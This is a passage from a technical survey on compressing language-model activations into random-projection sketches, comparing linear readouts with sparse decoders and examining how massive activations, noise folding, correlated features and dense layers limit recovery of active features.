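A random matrix can also expand activations into more dimensions, to make more of their structure accessible to a linear method. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) do this for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They multiply each activation by a Gaussian matrix with 8,192 or 16,384 rows and apply a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. In this larger space they add the difference between the averages for two sets of examples, then reverse both steps to return to the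 original width. Without the LeakyReLU, the matrix and its inverse would cancel and leave ordinary steering. With it, the averages also depend on how widely the activations vary, so two sets with the same average activation can still give a usable difference. On questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, Llama-3-8B gave answers that were both true and informative 34.9% of the time without steering, 37.1% with an existing method and 39.1% with the new one. The gain is uncertain because the evaluation used only part of a set of 81 questions and Pham and colleagues report the best of several steering strengths. In multiple-choice tests of six behaviours, the new method suppressed all six more strongly than standard steering did, and strengthened five of them more.

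## Listing all active features from a sketch

A probe for one feature reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on a sketch of 512 numbers. Listing every active feature is much harder, because the readout must classify all 65,536 features correctly on each input. If we know the dictionary, we can take the inner product of the sketch with each projected feature direction and list the features for which it exceeds 0.5.

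For an absent feature, this threshold is 4.5 standard deviations away at full width but 1.6 in a sketch of 512 numbers. With 65,486 absent features, that gives 0.2 false positives per input at full width and roughly 3,600 in the sketch. The list from the sketch also contains 47 of the 50 active features, so one entry in 77 is correct.

If we know that 50 features are active, we can keep the 50 highest readings instead.

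| Numbers kept | False positives at a threshold of 0.5 | Active features missed | Correct among the 50 highest readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,600 | 2.7 | 22 |
| 1,024 | 770 | 0.6 | 41 |
| 2,048 | 45 | 0.03 | 49 |
| 4,096 (the full layer) | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 50 |

(The entries are averages per input, assuming orthonormal rows and normally distributed interference.)

Published bounds on the number of dimensions needed to list all active features range from k log(m/k) to nearly k². Shi and colleagues point out that such bounds often seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions about the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error. The number of dimensions also depends on whether the decoder has to handle every possible set of active features.

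| Readout | Has to work for | Dimensions, up to constant factors | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every set of k features | between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m | 536,000 from the proof |
| Linear | one set, fixed before anyone draws the directions | k log m suffices | 6,560 from the proof |
| Sparse decoder | every set of k features | k log(m/k) suffices | about 494 for one fixed set |

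"Dimensions" means the width d for a layer and r for a sketch. A sketch with orthonormal rows behaves like a layer of width r when the feature directions are random, so the same laws apply to both.

### Linear readouts that never fail

Garg and colleagues presented the quadratic law at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The law gives the width needed for linear accessibility, where every reading is within ε of the true value whenever at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1.

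To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues fill A with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d and read each feature along its own direction. The inner product of two columns is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, its absolute value exceeds a bound μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so a width of

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

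keeps every overlap below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. The k active features can then contribute at most kμ to any reading. Setting μ to ε/k keeps the error below ε, and the square in k² comes from this choice. The proof allows for the case in which all k overlaps have the same sign.

In the running example, an error of 0.5 requires μ = 0.01, and the formula gives about 536,000 dimensions at δ = 1%. This is about eight times the number of features, and 65,536 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own axis with no interference. At this sparsity and tolerance, the construction saves space only when there are more than about 630,000 features.

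The lower bound is harder to prove. Overlap between feature directions doesn't always harm the readings, so it isn't enough to show that m directions can't fit into a narrow layer without some of them overlapping strongly. Suppose we start with any dictionary that works and give the layer two extra dimensions. We add the same long vector along one of them to every feature direction, and a long vector along the other to every readout vector. The two added vectors are perpendicular, so no reading changes. If both are three times as long as the original vectors, any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own readout vector. Garg and colleagues use a similar construction to argue that the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE can both be correct and still point in different directions.

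The proof therefore uses the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between readout vectors and feature directions, which form an m by m matrix of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries lie within ε of 1, because each feature must be read correctly when it is active alone. An off-diagonal entry counts as large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. Stated directly, the argument has three steps.

1. No row contains 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features would push the reading of an absent feature beyond ε.
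2. Draw a graph with a line between two features whenever either has a large entry in the other's row. Each feature has fewer than 4k lines on average. By Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph needs to avoid large unconnected groups, at least m/(4k + 1) features have no lines among themselves.
3. The part of the matrix that belongs to these features has entries near 1 on the diagonal and only small ones elsewhere. Alon's theorem on such matrices, which also gave a lower bound for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, says that its rank is at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) for a fixed ε. The width d can't be smaller than this rank.

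The theorem requires ε > k^(3/2)√5/√m because Alon's theorem doesn't apply when the small entries are too small for the size of the matrix. In the running example, ε would have to exceed 3.09. A readout that always returned 0 would have a smaller error than that, so the theorem doesn't apply to the example. With 50 active features and an error of 0.5, it applies only if there are more than 2.5 million features in total. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, but the natural logarithm of 65,536 is only about 11, and the example has 50 active features.

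A cruder calculation does cover the example. The square of a matrix's trace is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries. If no set of 50 features can make a reading wrong by more than 0.5, the squares of the off-diagonal entries in any row add up to at most about 6.8. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry, which is at least 0.5, makes the diagonal entries 1 and the sum of squares in each row at most 28.2. The rank is therefore at least 65,536/28.2, or about 2,300. A sketch of 512 numbers limits the rank to 512, so no choice of readout vectors can keep every error below 0.5 for all sets of 50 features.

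Garg and colleagues also prove a version for features that are either present or absent, where each reading only has to fall on the correct side of its feature's threshold. The required width has the same order. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not reduce it, because if a threshold separates the outputs of an increasing function into two groups, another threshold separates the inputs into the same groups. They state this version for k < √m, which the example satisfies. However, the proof as written seems to need roughly k³ < m/4 to apply Alon's theorem, and the example does not satisfy that condition.

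### Linear readouts that rarely fail

Vompa's law for one fixed set of active features and random directions requires much less, because it allows a small probability of failure.

The proof starts with the overlap between a readout direction aᵢ and another random direction aⱼ. The moments of this overlap are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d, so the mean of exp(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for any number λ. The overlaps with the k active features are independent. Multiplying their bounds shows that the mean of exp(λ × interference) is at most exp(λ²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality with λ = dt/k then limits the chance that the interference exceeds t to exp(−dt²/(2k)). Counting both signs and all m features gives

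P(some reading is off by t or more) ≤ 2m exp(−dt²/(2k))

and this is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2m/δ)

For 50 active features, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives a sufficient width of about 6,560 dimensions, which is more than the layer's 4,096. The formula is conservative, and with normal tails about 5,240 dimensions would limit false positives to 1% of inputs. With 4,096 dimensions, about 18% of inputs produce at least one false positive.

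We can see why the two linear laws differ by trying to extend Vompa's argument to every set of active features. There are about e⁴⁰⁶ ways to choose 50 features from 65,536. Requiring the bound to hold for all of them at once replaces ln(2m/δ), which is 16.4, with about 423 and raises the required width to about 169,000. In general, the logarithm of the number of sets grows like k log(m/k), so the required width is again of order k².

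A random dictionary of moderate width therefore works for nearly all sets of features and fails for a few, such as the set of 50 features that overlap most with one absent feature. If training places features that often occur together in similar directions, Vompa's bound no longer covers the sets that occur most often.

Rauhut and colleagues prove a companion result in which the dictionary is fixed and only the projection is random. Suppose every active feature in an activation has a larger reading than every absent one, and define the relative gap as the gap between the two groups divided by the length of h. The sketch then gives the same list of active features with high probability if r is at least of order log m divided by the square of the relative gap. For k equal, perpendicular features, the relative gap is 1/√k, so r of order k log m is again enough. This guarantee also holds for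 one activation at a time. Rauhut and colleagues cite a result showing that, for perpendicular features, once S has been drawn, the linear readout fails on some activation with k active features unless r is quadratic in k.

### How sparse decoders work

A linear readout treats the interference in each reading as noise, even though it comes from other features in the same dictionary. A sparse decoder uses the dictionary to find a small set of features that together account for all the readings.

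In principle, very short sketches are enough to identify the active features. Two different lists of at most 50 features differ in at most 100 entries. If every set of 100 projected directions is linearly independent, as is almost certain for random directions when r is at least 100, the two lists can't give the same sketch. But finding the right list by trying every set would take about 2⁵⁸⁶ attempts, and Rauhut and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard. The algorithms in use avoid this exhaustive search but need longer sketches.

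**Basis pursuit** replaces the number of active features with the sum of their absolute values. It solves

minimise |x₁| + … + |xₘ| subject to (SA)x = y

in three steps:

1. Write each value as a difference of two numbers that are at least zero, xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ.
2. Minimise the sum of all the u's and v's, subject to the r equations that make the features add up to the sketch. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In the example, it has 131,072 unknowns and 512 equations.
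3. List the features for which uᵢ − vᵢ isn't zero.

A linear program of this kind always has a solution with at most r nonzero unknowns, so the result is sparse, but it can contain the wrong features. Suppose two neighbouring directions in the pentagon from the first section are active at value 1. Their sum points exactly away from a third direction. Basis pursuit returns that single feature at −1.62, because 1.62 is smaller than 1 + 1. If we know that feature values can't be negative, we can leave out the v's, and the program then finds the correct two features.

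**Orthogonal matching pursuit** builds the list one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty list and call the whole sketch the residual.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every projected direction, and add the feature with the largest absolute value to the list.
3. Fit the values of all listed features to the original sketch by least squares. The part of the sketch that they don't explain is the new residual.
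4. Return to step 2 until the list has k features or the residual is small enough.

Plain matching pursuit skips the least-squares fit and only subtracts the contribution of the newest feature.

In a sketch of 512 numbers, the largest reading among the 50 active features is typically about 1.7, and the largest absolute reading among the absent features is about 1.4, so the algorithm usually makes the right first choice. Each correct choice removes one source of interference and makes the next choice easier. An early mistake is more serious, because the algorithm never removes a feature from the list.

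**Iterative hard thresholding** revises the whole list at every step:

1. Start with all values at zero.
2. Compute the residual, which is the sketch minus the contribution of the current list.
3. Take the inner product of the residual with every projected direction, multiply it by a step size, and add it to the current value of that feature.
4. Keep the k largest values, set the rest to zero and return to step 2.

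With a step size of 1, the first round gives the 50 highest linear readings, of which about 22 are correct at r = 512. The squared error of the values is then about 66, compared with 50 for an empty list. The algorithm can remove wrong features later, but from such a poor start it may not converge to the right list. Smaller steps can help. A related method, the LASSO, minimises the squared residual plus a penalty proportional to the sum of absolute values, so it doesn't require the list to reproduce a noisy sketch exactly.

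All these decoders take much more computation than writing the sketch. One round of readings takes m × r multiplications, about 34 million in the example. Matching pursuit needs 50 rounds, or 1.7 billion multiplications per token, before counting the least-squares fits. This may be acceptable for a few thousand inputs that someone wants to examine, but the total becomes very large over a billion tokens.

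Rauhut and colleagues compared basis pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and a linear readout that keeps the k largest readings. Their dictionary contained 512 directions in 256 dimensions, half of them coordinate axes and half cosine waves. They projected the signals to between 64 and 224 numbers and tried 100 signals at each setting. The linear readout recovered the fewest lists of active features, even though it was tested on signals whose active values were equal in size, which makes its task easier. Basis pursuit did only slightly better than orthogonal matching pursuit and took far more computation.

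### A condition that covers every set

Guarantees that hold for every set of k features usually depend on the restricted isometry constant δₖ, the distortion measure from the section on interference. Two vectors with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so if δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different vectors of this kind can't have the same sketch.

Basis pursuit needs more than that. Rauhut and colleagues quote a theorem of Candès, Romberg and Tao, which says that it recovers every list of k features exactly from a noiseless sketch if

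δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2

If the sketch contains noise, the error in the recovered values is at most a constant times the length of the noise vector. The constant is no more than 15.41 when δ₄ₖ is at most 1/3.

For a sketch, the relevant matrix is SA, and the distortions of S and A roughly add. One random S can therefore serve every set once r is of order k log(m/k), provided the dictionary's own distortion is already small. To check the dictionary, Rauhut and colleagues use the fact that δₖ is at most k − 1 times the coherence. They obtain a distortion of at most 1/3 for SA if

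k − 1 ≤ 1/(16 × coherence) and r ≥ 356(k ln(m/k) + 5.57 + t)

with a failure probability of e⁻ᵗ for Gaussian or random-sign projections.

The running example is far from meeting these conditions. The layer's coherence is about 0.10, so the first inequality holds for only one feature, and basis pursuit would require that inequality to hold for 4k.

A direct estimate of the distortion is less crude than coherence, but it also suggests that the basis pursuit condition fails. In a sketch of 512 numbers, random matrix theory gives a distortion of about 1.6 for a typical set of 200 features and about 1.4 for 150. The left side of the condition is therefore at least 6, but the limit is 2. Even at full width, typical sets bring the left side to 1.9, and the worst sets almost certainly push it past 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so basis pursuit can still succeed on most inputs.

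*Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (2010) places the condition on S alone instead of on the product SA. S must preserve the lengths of activations that are sums of a few feature directions, which nearly all standard random matrices do. This kind of condition is suited to recovering the activation h, but it doesn't by itself guarantee the correct list of active features. Recovery of h can succeed even if two features are too similar to tell which one is active.

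### How many numbers basis pursuit needs

We can get a much sharper answer if we ask about one fixed list and a random matrix. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved in *Living on the edge* that basis pursuit switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success as r passes a threshold, and showed how to calculate the threshold.

Basis pursuit fails if we can change the correct list without changing the sketch or increasing the sum of absolute values. The changes that leave the sketch unchanged form a random subspace of dimension m − r. The changes that don't increase the sum lie in a cone. Amelunxen and colleagues define a statistical dimension for every cone, which equals the ordinary dimension when the cone is a subspace. A random subspace usually misses the cone if their dimensions add up to less than m, so recovery usually succeeds once r exceeds the cone's statistical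 dimension.

For a list with k nonzero values, the statistical dimension is approximately the smallest value, over all τ ≥ 0, of

k(1 + τ²) + (m − k) × mean of max(|z| − τ, 0)²

where z is a standard normal variable. In the running example, the best τ is about 2.71. The first term is then 417 and the second is 77, so the threshold is about 494. The formula can only overestimate, and by at most 2√(m/k), which is 72 here. The true threshold therefore lies between 422 and 494, and a sketch of 512 numbers is just long enough.

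The theorem assumes a matrix with independent normal entries. If S has orthonormal rows and the feature directions are random, SA is such a matrix, except that its columns vary in scale by about 1%. A Gaussian S gives the same result, because its uneven stretching worsens only the simple linear readout.

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 50 of 65,536 features active | 494 |
| 50 of 131,072 features active | 548 |
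| 100 of 65,536 features active | 882 |
| 50 of 65,536 active, values known not to be negative | 441 |

(The last row applies the same method to a smaller cone, which excludes changes that would make an absent feature negative.)

Doubling the number of features requires only 54 more numbers, whereas doubling the number active at once requires 388 more. The margin at r = 512 is therefore thin, since 52 active features would use it up by the signed formula. Ruling out negative values widens the margin somewhat. At full width, the signed formula puts the limit at about 670 active features, so the layer has ample room for a sparse decoder.

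With 494 numbers, recovery succeeds about half the time, so reliable recovery takes a longer sketch. The theorem guarantees 99% success only at about 494 + 6.9√m, or 2,270 numbers, which is probably far more than such sparse lists need. In simulations with vectors of length 100, the predicted threshold almost coincided with the point where half the trials succeeded, and the transition from failure to success was narrower when few entries were nonzero. A more detailed theorem by Amelunxen and colleagues accounts for this narrowing.

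From a sketch of 512 numbers, a linear readout that keeps the 50 highest readings gets about 22 of the 50 active features right, while basis pursuit can often recover all 50. This comparison assumes an exact sketch, a perfectly known dictionary and an activation containing only those 50 features. Real activations also contain noise and features of unequal strength, and a margin of 18 numbers leaves little room for either.

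### Tests of iterative decoders

Vompa tested whether this advantage appears when the decoder is part of an SAE. An ordinary SAE computes all its coefficients in one pass, with a linear map followed by a ReLU or by a rule that keeps the k largest, so it is subject to the limits of linear readouts. Vompa compared an ordinary SAE with two iterative versions. IHT-SAE refines the single-pass coefficients by iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes, and MP-SAE, from earlier work, uses matching pursuit.

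The synthetic test had 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with between 1 and 49 active at a time. Vompa trained each SAE for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 samples, with and without noise, and measured how well it identified the active features on 2,048 new samples. The score was F1, which penalises both missed features and false positives. The SAEs also had to learn the dictionary, so Vompa matched each true direction to the most similar learned one before scoring.

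At this size, the linear guarantee with an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1% covers only one active feature. The basis pursuit threshold allows about 26 if the dictionary is known and there is no noise. An iterative encoder could therefore improve a lot on a single pass, and Vompa reports that refinement recovered features beyond the linear limit. Vompa plots its results as curves and gives no table of scores, so it is hard to say how much of the gap refinement closed.

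Vompa also calculated a kind of ideal encoder for the linear readout. When adding up the directions, it weights the active features so that their readings stand out as clearly as possible from the others, instead of using the true feature values as weights. For example, if interference lowers one feature's reading to 0, the encoder can increase that feature's weight to compensate. This outperformed the regular linear readout. A network could in principle learn to do the same when it writes features into a layer, which would make them easier to read than the formulas for fixed weights suggest.

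MP-SAE adds at most one new feature per round, so its ideal number of rounds equals the number of active features, which is usually unknown. In IHT-SAE, the number of rounds and the number of features kept are separate settings.

For trained models, Vompa used activations from layer 5 of CLIP ViT-Base, an image encoder, on photographs of pets, and from layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B on simple stories. The SAEs had four times as many directions as the layer had dimensions and could use 32 at a time. R² measures how much of the activations' variance the SAE reproduces. The added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

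| Encoder | CLIP, R² | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, R² | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| 4 thresholding rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| 8 thresholding rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| 16 thresholding rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| 32 rounds of matching pursuit | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

(The values are averages over three training runs. The original losses were 1.70 for CLIP and 1.98 for Qwen3-4B. The last two rows take the same amount of computation.)

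On CLIP, every iterative encoder cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, 4 rounds of thresholding made almost no difference, and 8 or 16 rounds added more loss than a single pass. Matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half.

Vompa attributes the difference to the sizes of the coefficients. In Qwen3-4B, a few are enormous and the rest fall off steeply. Matching pursuit removes the largest contributions first, so they no longer distort the readings of smaller ones, while thresholding updates all the coefficients together. In CLIP, the coefficients are more even, and the two methods perform similarly. Consistent with this, the R² values for Qwen3-4B barely differ between encoders whose added losses differ by a factor of three, probably because a few huge coefficients make up nearly all the variance.

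The table doesn't show that matching pursuit found more of the model's real features, because those features are unknown. Each encoder also learned its own dictionary, so part of the gain could come from a better dictionary. All the encoders read full-width activations, which give a sparse decoder far more dimensions to work with than a sketch does.

Vompa suggests that the network itself may decode features iteratively, and cites a proof that transformers can run algorithms of this type over several layers. If trained models do this, they could pack features more densely than any single linear readout can handle. Vompa calls this link to real language models speculative. If the link holds, the models' activations would have less room for further compression than linear probes suggest, and a sketch could lose features that the network can still read.

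## Feature arrangements that defeat a sketch

In the running example, the 50 active features have the same strength, occur independently and point in random directions, and the activation contains nothing else. Real layers differ from this in several ways. Some differences hide information in the layer itself, while others make it unreadable only after projection.

Repeating a failed reading on the full activation, with the best decoder available, can help show whether the layer or the projection caused the failure. If the reading fails there too, the layer has probably already lost the distinction, and a longer sketch won't bring it back. If it succeeds, the projection caused the failure. This check needs full activations, so anyone who stores sketches should also keep a small sample of the originals.

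### One strong feature among weak ones

The variance of the interference is the sum of the squared values of the other active features, divided by r, so strong features contribute disproportionately. If 50 features of size 1 are active, increasing one of them to size 20 raises the sum of squares from 50 to 449.

| Active features | Noise, full layer | Noise, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of size 1 | 0.110 | 0.313 |
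| 49 of size 1 and one of size 20 | 0.331 | 0.936 |
| The same, after subtracting the strong feature | 0.109 | 0.309 |
| The same, subtracting along a direction with cosine 0.95 to the true one | 0.147 | 0.415 |

In the sketch, the AUROC for a feature of size 1 drops from 0.99 to 0.78. It is still 0.98 at full width, so the weak features are present in the layer and only the projection makes them hard to read.

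The strong feature shifts every other feature's reading, typically by about 0.9 up or down. The shift for any one feature is always the same, because the overlap between two projected directions is fixed once S is drawn. So if the strong feature is active only some of the time, a histogram of another feature's readings has two peaks.

Subtraction works well because the strong feature is the easiest to read. Its reading is 20 with an error of about 0.31, and subtracting an amount that is off by that much changes the other readings by only about 0.014. However, the estimate of the feature's direction has to be accurate. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one, subtraction leaves a remainder of length 6.2, as the last row of the table shows.

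Matching pursuit benefits in the same way when feature sizes fall off steeply, as they do in Qwen3-4B. Suppose each active feature is 0.9 times as large as the one before it. Once a decoder has removed all the larger features, the next one is 11 times as large as the noise from all the smaller ones. If we read all the features at once instead, the 30th is less than half as large as the noise.

### Massive activations in language models

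Language models contain a much more extreme case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single coordinates thousands of times larger than the typical one. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where activations have 4,096 coordinates, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values occurred in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

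*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in newer Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, later blocks carry them almost unchanged, and blocks near the end cancel them. Sketches of the first few layers therefore avoid the problem.

In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts, giving a combined length of about 2,970. The rest of the activation probably has a length of around 20, judging by the typical coordinate. If 50 equal features made up the rest, each would have size 2.8. In a sketch of 512 numbers, the two massive coordinates would add noise of about 131 to every reading.

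A full-width probe can simply give these two coordinates zero weight. In the sketch, they affect all 512 numbers.

The massive values hardly depend on the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model's accuracy on a set of standard tests stayed at 68.9%, whereas setting them to zero reduced it to 36.8%. But the values still vary by about 5.5%, so subtracting their averages leaves noise of about 7, more than twice the size of a feature. Subtracting the average over all tokens would help even less, since nearly all tokens lack the massive values.

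It is better to set the two coordinates to zero before sketching and store them separately. For sketches that already exist, anyone with the seed for S can project out the two corresponding columns of S, which leaves 510 of the 512 dimensions. Dropping the affected tokens also works, and they are easy to find because their sketches have more than a hundred times the norm of the others.

Keeping them in would distort any statistic based on variance. In a text of 4,096 tokens, two such tokens would account for roughly 90% of the total squared length. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that a few principal components, sometimes only one or two, dominate the variance in layers with very large values. Models without such values needed hundreds of components. Whether a study finds very large values may depend on which tokens it includes. Li and Subramani found no value above about 40 in Llama-3-8B,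 while Sun, Canziani and colleagues list Llama 3 8B among the models with massive activations.

Future models may not have this problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a few such coordinates, but it also cites Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by choosing a different optimizer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the model's normalisation, without making it worse at predicting text.

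### Noise folding

Projection amplifies the remainder ξ, the part of an activation that the dictionary doesn't explain. If ξ has the same variance in every direction, its variance in each direction grows by a factor of d/r, or 8 here, because orthonormal rows rescaled to preserve lengths make SSᵀ equal to d/r times the identity matrix. This is called noise folding in compressed sensing. Errors introduced after the projection, such as from rounding the stored numbers, aren't amplified. Vompa's guarantee for noisy readings adds the noise directly to the vector being read, so anyone who applies it to a sketch has to multiply the layer's noise variance by d/r first.

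An SAE's reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how large the remainder is. In Vompa's experiments, the single-pass SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained on CLIP. If the same share of the squared length were unexplained in the running example, the remainder would have a squared length of 21, the same as 21 additional active features would add. If it were spread evenly over all directions, it would raise the noise in the sketch from 0.313 to 0.374 and lower the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.97.

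The remainder affects a sparse decoder more. Basis pursuit has to reproduce the sketch exactly, so it uses extra features to fit the remainder and returns about 512 features instead of 50. The LASSO avoids this but may miss weak features. If the remainder consisted of 21 real features that the SAE had missed, adding them to the dictionary would remove the noise. But basis pursuit would then need a sketch of about 660 numbers, so 512 would still be too few.

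Explained variance can be high even when an SAE reconstructs the smaller coefficients poorly. On Qwen3-4B, where a few huge coefficients probably dominate the variance, the same kind of SAE left 0.11% of the variance unexplained. If those coefficients made up 99% of the variance and the SAE reproduced them perfectly, it would have missed 11% of the remaining variance. The unexplained share is therefore more informative when it is computed after removing any massive activations.

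No decoder can undo noise folding for a single input, although a longer sketch reduces it. Averaging over many inputs also helps if the remainder varies independently across them.

### Inputs that the layer already confuses

The three directions at 120° from the first section give the same activation when all three features are active at equal strength as when none are. Shi and colleagues point out that if feature values can't be negative and only one feature is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly at any strength. When all three are active at equal strength, the same decoder returns zero for each, so the error grows without limit as the features get stronger.

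Two lists of features collide when their difference lies in the dictionary's null space, the set of value lists that produce a zero activation. A dictionary with 65,536 columns and 4,096 rows has a null space of at least 61,440 dimensions, so many lists collide, but collisions matter only if they involve few features. As with sketches, lists of at most k features can't collide if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The triangle violates this condition for k ≥ 2 because its three directions are linearly dependent.

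Training can produce triangles because all three features are rarely active together. If they were independent and each were active as often as a feature in the running example, this would happen about once in two billion tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that when features have to share dimensions, those that seldom occur together tend to end up in the same small group. Collisions then happen on inputs that are very rare in training but could be common in a different kind of text.

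A random projection rarely creates exact collisions between sparse lists, but it makes near-collisions worse. If the three directions add up to a vector of length 0.3 instead of zero, S roughly preserves this length but increases the interference, as it does with nearly parallel features. The AUROC for telling "all active" from "none active" then falls from 0.97 at full width to 0.75 in the sketch. A longer sketch would help here, but not with an exact collision, where the AUROC is 0.5 for any r, including the full width.

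### Features that usually occur together

The directions of correlated features often overlap in ways that help on ordinary inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* measured this with a network that compressed a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage into a narrow layer, then reconstructed the list. When the input contained only "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word very poorly. On real passages, it accounted for more than half the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

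This helps only when the context is familiar. Suppose ten other features usually occur with a given feature, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with that feature and is perpendicular to the other nine.

| Active features | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Neither the feature nor its companions | 0 |
| The feature and all ten companions | 2 |
| The feature alone | 1 |
| The ten companions alone | 1 |

On familiar inputs, the readings are 0 and 2, twice as far apart as for an isolated feature. On unusual inputs, the feature alone and its companions alone give the same reading. Projection preserves these averages, so a sketch behaves similarly. The layer and the sketch would therefore both look better in tests on ordinary text than the formulas for random directions predict, and the tests would not show the failure on unusual inputs.

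The layer still holds the distinction in this example. A probe along the part of the feature direction that is perpendicular to all ten companions has a signal of 0.95 and doesn't respond to them. Its separation is 8.6 at full width and 3.0 in the sketch, where removing the companions uses up ten dimensions. Training such a probe requires either examples with unusual combinations of features or the companions' directions. But in other cases, Elhage and colleagues saw correlated features merge into a single feature. The layer then stores only the combination, and no probe can separate the parts.

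*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested unusual combinations of features on artificial data. In the simplest version, the first feature occurred with the second during training, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occurred together. A decoder then had to detect the first feature when it occurred with the third. During training, it could have relied on evidence from the second feature instead of the first.

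A sparse decoder given the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, with between 50 and 10,000 features. It solves each input separately, so it doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. When the dictionary also had to be learned, the sparse decoder reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations, but it was less accurate than the probe with more features. SAEs had no consistent advantage over probes. Giving the SAE's dictionary to a better decoder barely helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

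The sparse decoder with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% on eight classification tasks using real activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for the SAE. These tasks don't test unusual combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so it remains unclear how often this problem occurs in language models.

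### Too many active features

A linear readout gets worse gradually as more features become active. Going from 50 to 75 active features raises the noise in the sketch from 0.313 to 0.383. A sparse decoder can fail abruptly, because basis pursuit would need about 694 numbers to recover 75 features and the sketch has only 512. The full-width activation has more than enough numbers for basis pursuit to recover either 50 or 75 features.

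The number of active features probably varies from token to token, so a sketch with enough dimensions for the average input may have too few for many others. When all active features have size 1, the sketch's squared norm can be used to detect these inputs, because it is about equal to the number of active features. Its standard deviation is 3 for 50 features, so inputs with 75 are easy to spot and set aside. This doesn't work after RMSNorm, which gives all activations the same norm, or when features differ in strength.

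Subtracting the average sketch reduces the noise from features that are rarely off. Suppose we add 500 features to the running example, each active in 90% of inputs, so that about 500 features are active in total. With one threshold for all readings, the noise is 0.99, most of it from a constant offset in each reading. Subtracting the average sketch removes this offset and lowers the noise to 0.43, because a feature that is nearly always on varies little.

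Centring is not enough for a sparse decoder, because it leaves all 500 frequent features with small nonzero values on every input. If each one always has the same value when it is on, we can subtract all 500 at that value and look for the ones that are off. About 50 are off, which together with the 50 ordinary features makes 100 nonzero values and requires about 882 numbers. If the frequent features were on in 99% of inputs, about 535 numbers would be enough. If their values vary continuously, the decoder has to fit all 500 freely, which uses up 500 dimensions and leaves 3,596 at full width but only 12 in the sketch.

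Language models have coordinates that are large on most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied such coordinates in the last layer of many models and found that they serve to predict frequent words. When only these coordinates were left, the models predicted just a few very common tokens. These coordinates differ from massive activations, which affect only particular tokens. A coordinate isn't necessarily a feature, but if only a few coordinates behave this way, removing them from a sketch loses little.

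The worst case for a sketch is a layer full of features that are often active. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how an SAE's total activity is distributed across its features. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more effective features than neurons. They suggest that the networks avoid superposition because their inputs aren't sparse.

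A layer of this kind might have 4,096 features at right angles to one another, each active half the time. Every feature can be read from the full layer without interference. In a sketch of 512 numbers, the noise is 1.32 even after centring, and the AUROC is 0.70. The sketch loses most of the information in the layer, and a sparse decoder doesn't help because the activations aren't sparse.

### Circles, curves and surfaces

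When a feature lies on a circle, as the months of the year do in some language models, each value has its own angle. A probe along the March direction reads 1 for March, 0.87 for February and April, and 0.5 for January and May. This gradual decline is a sign that the readout should use two numbers to find the angle instead of one number to detect a month.

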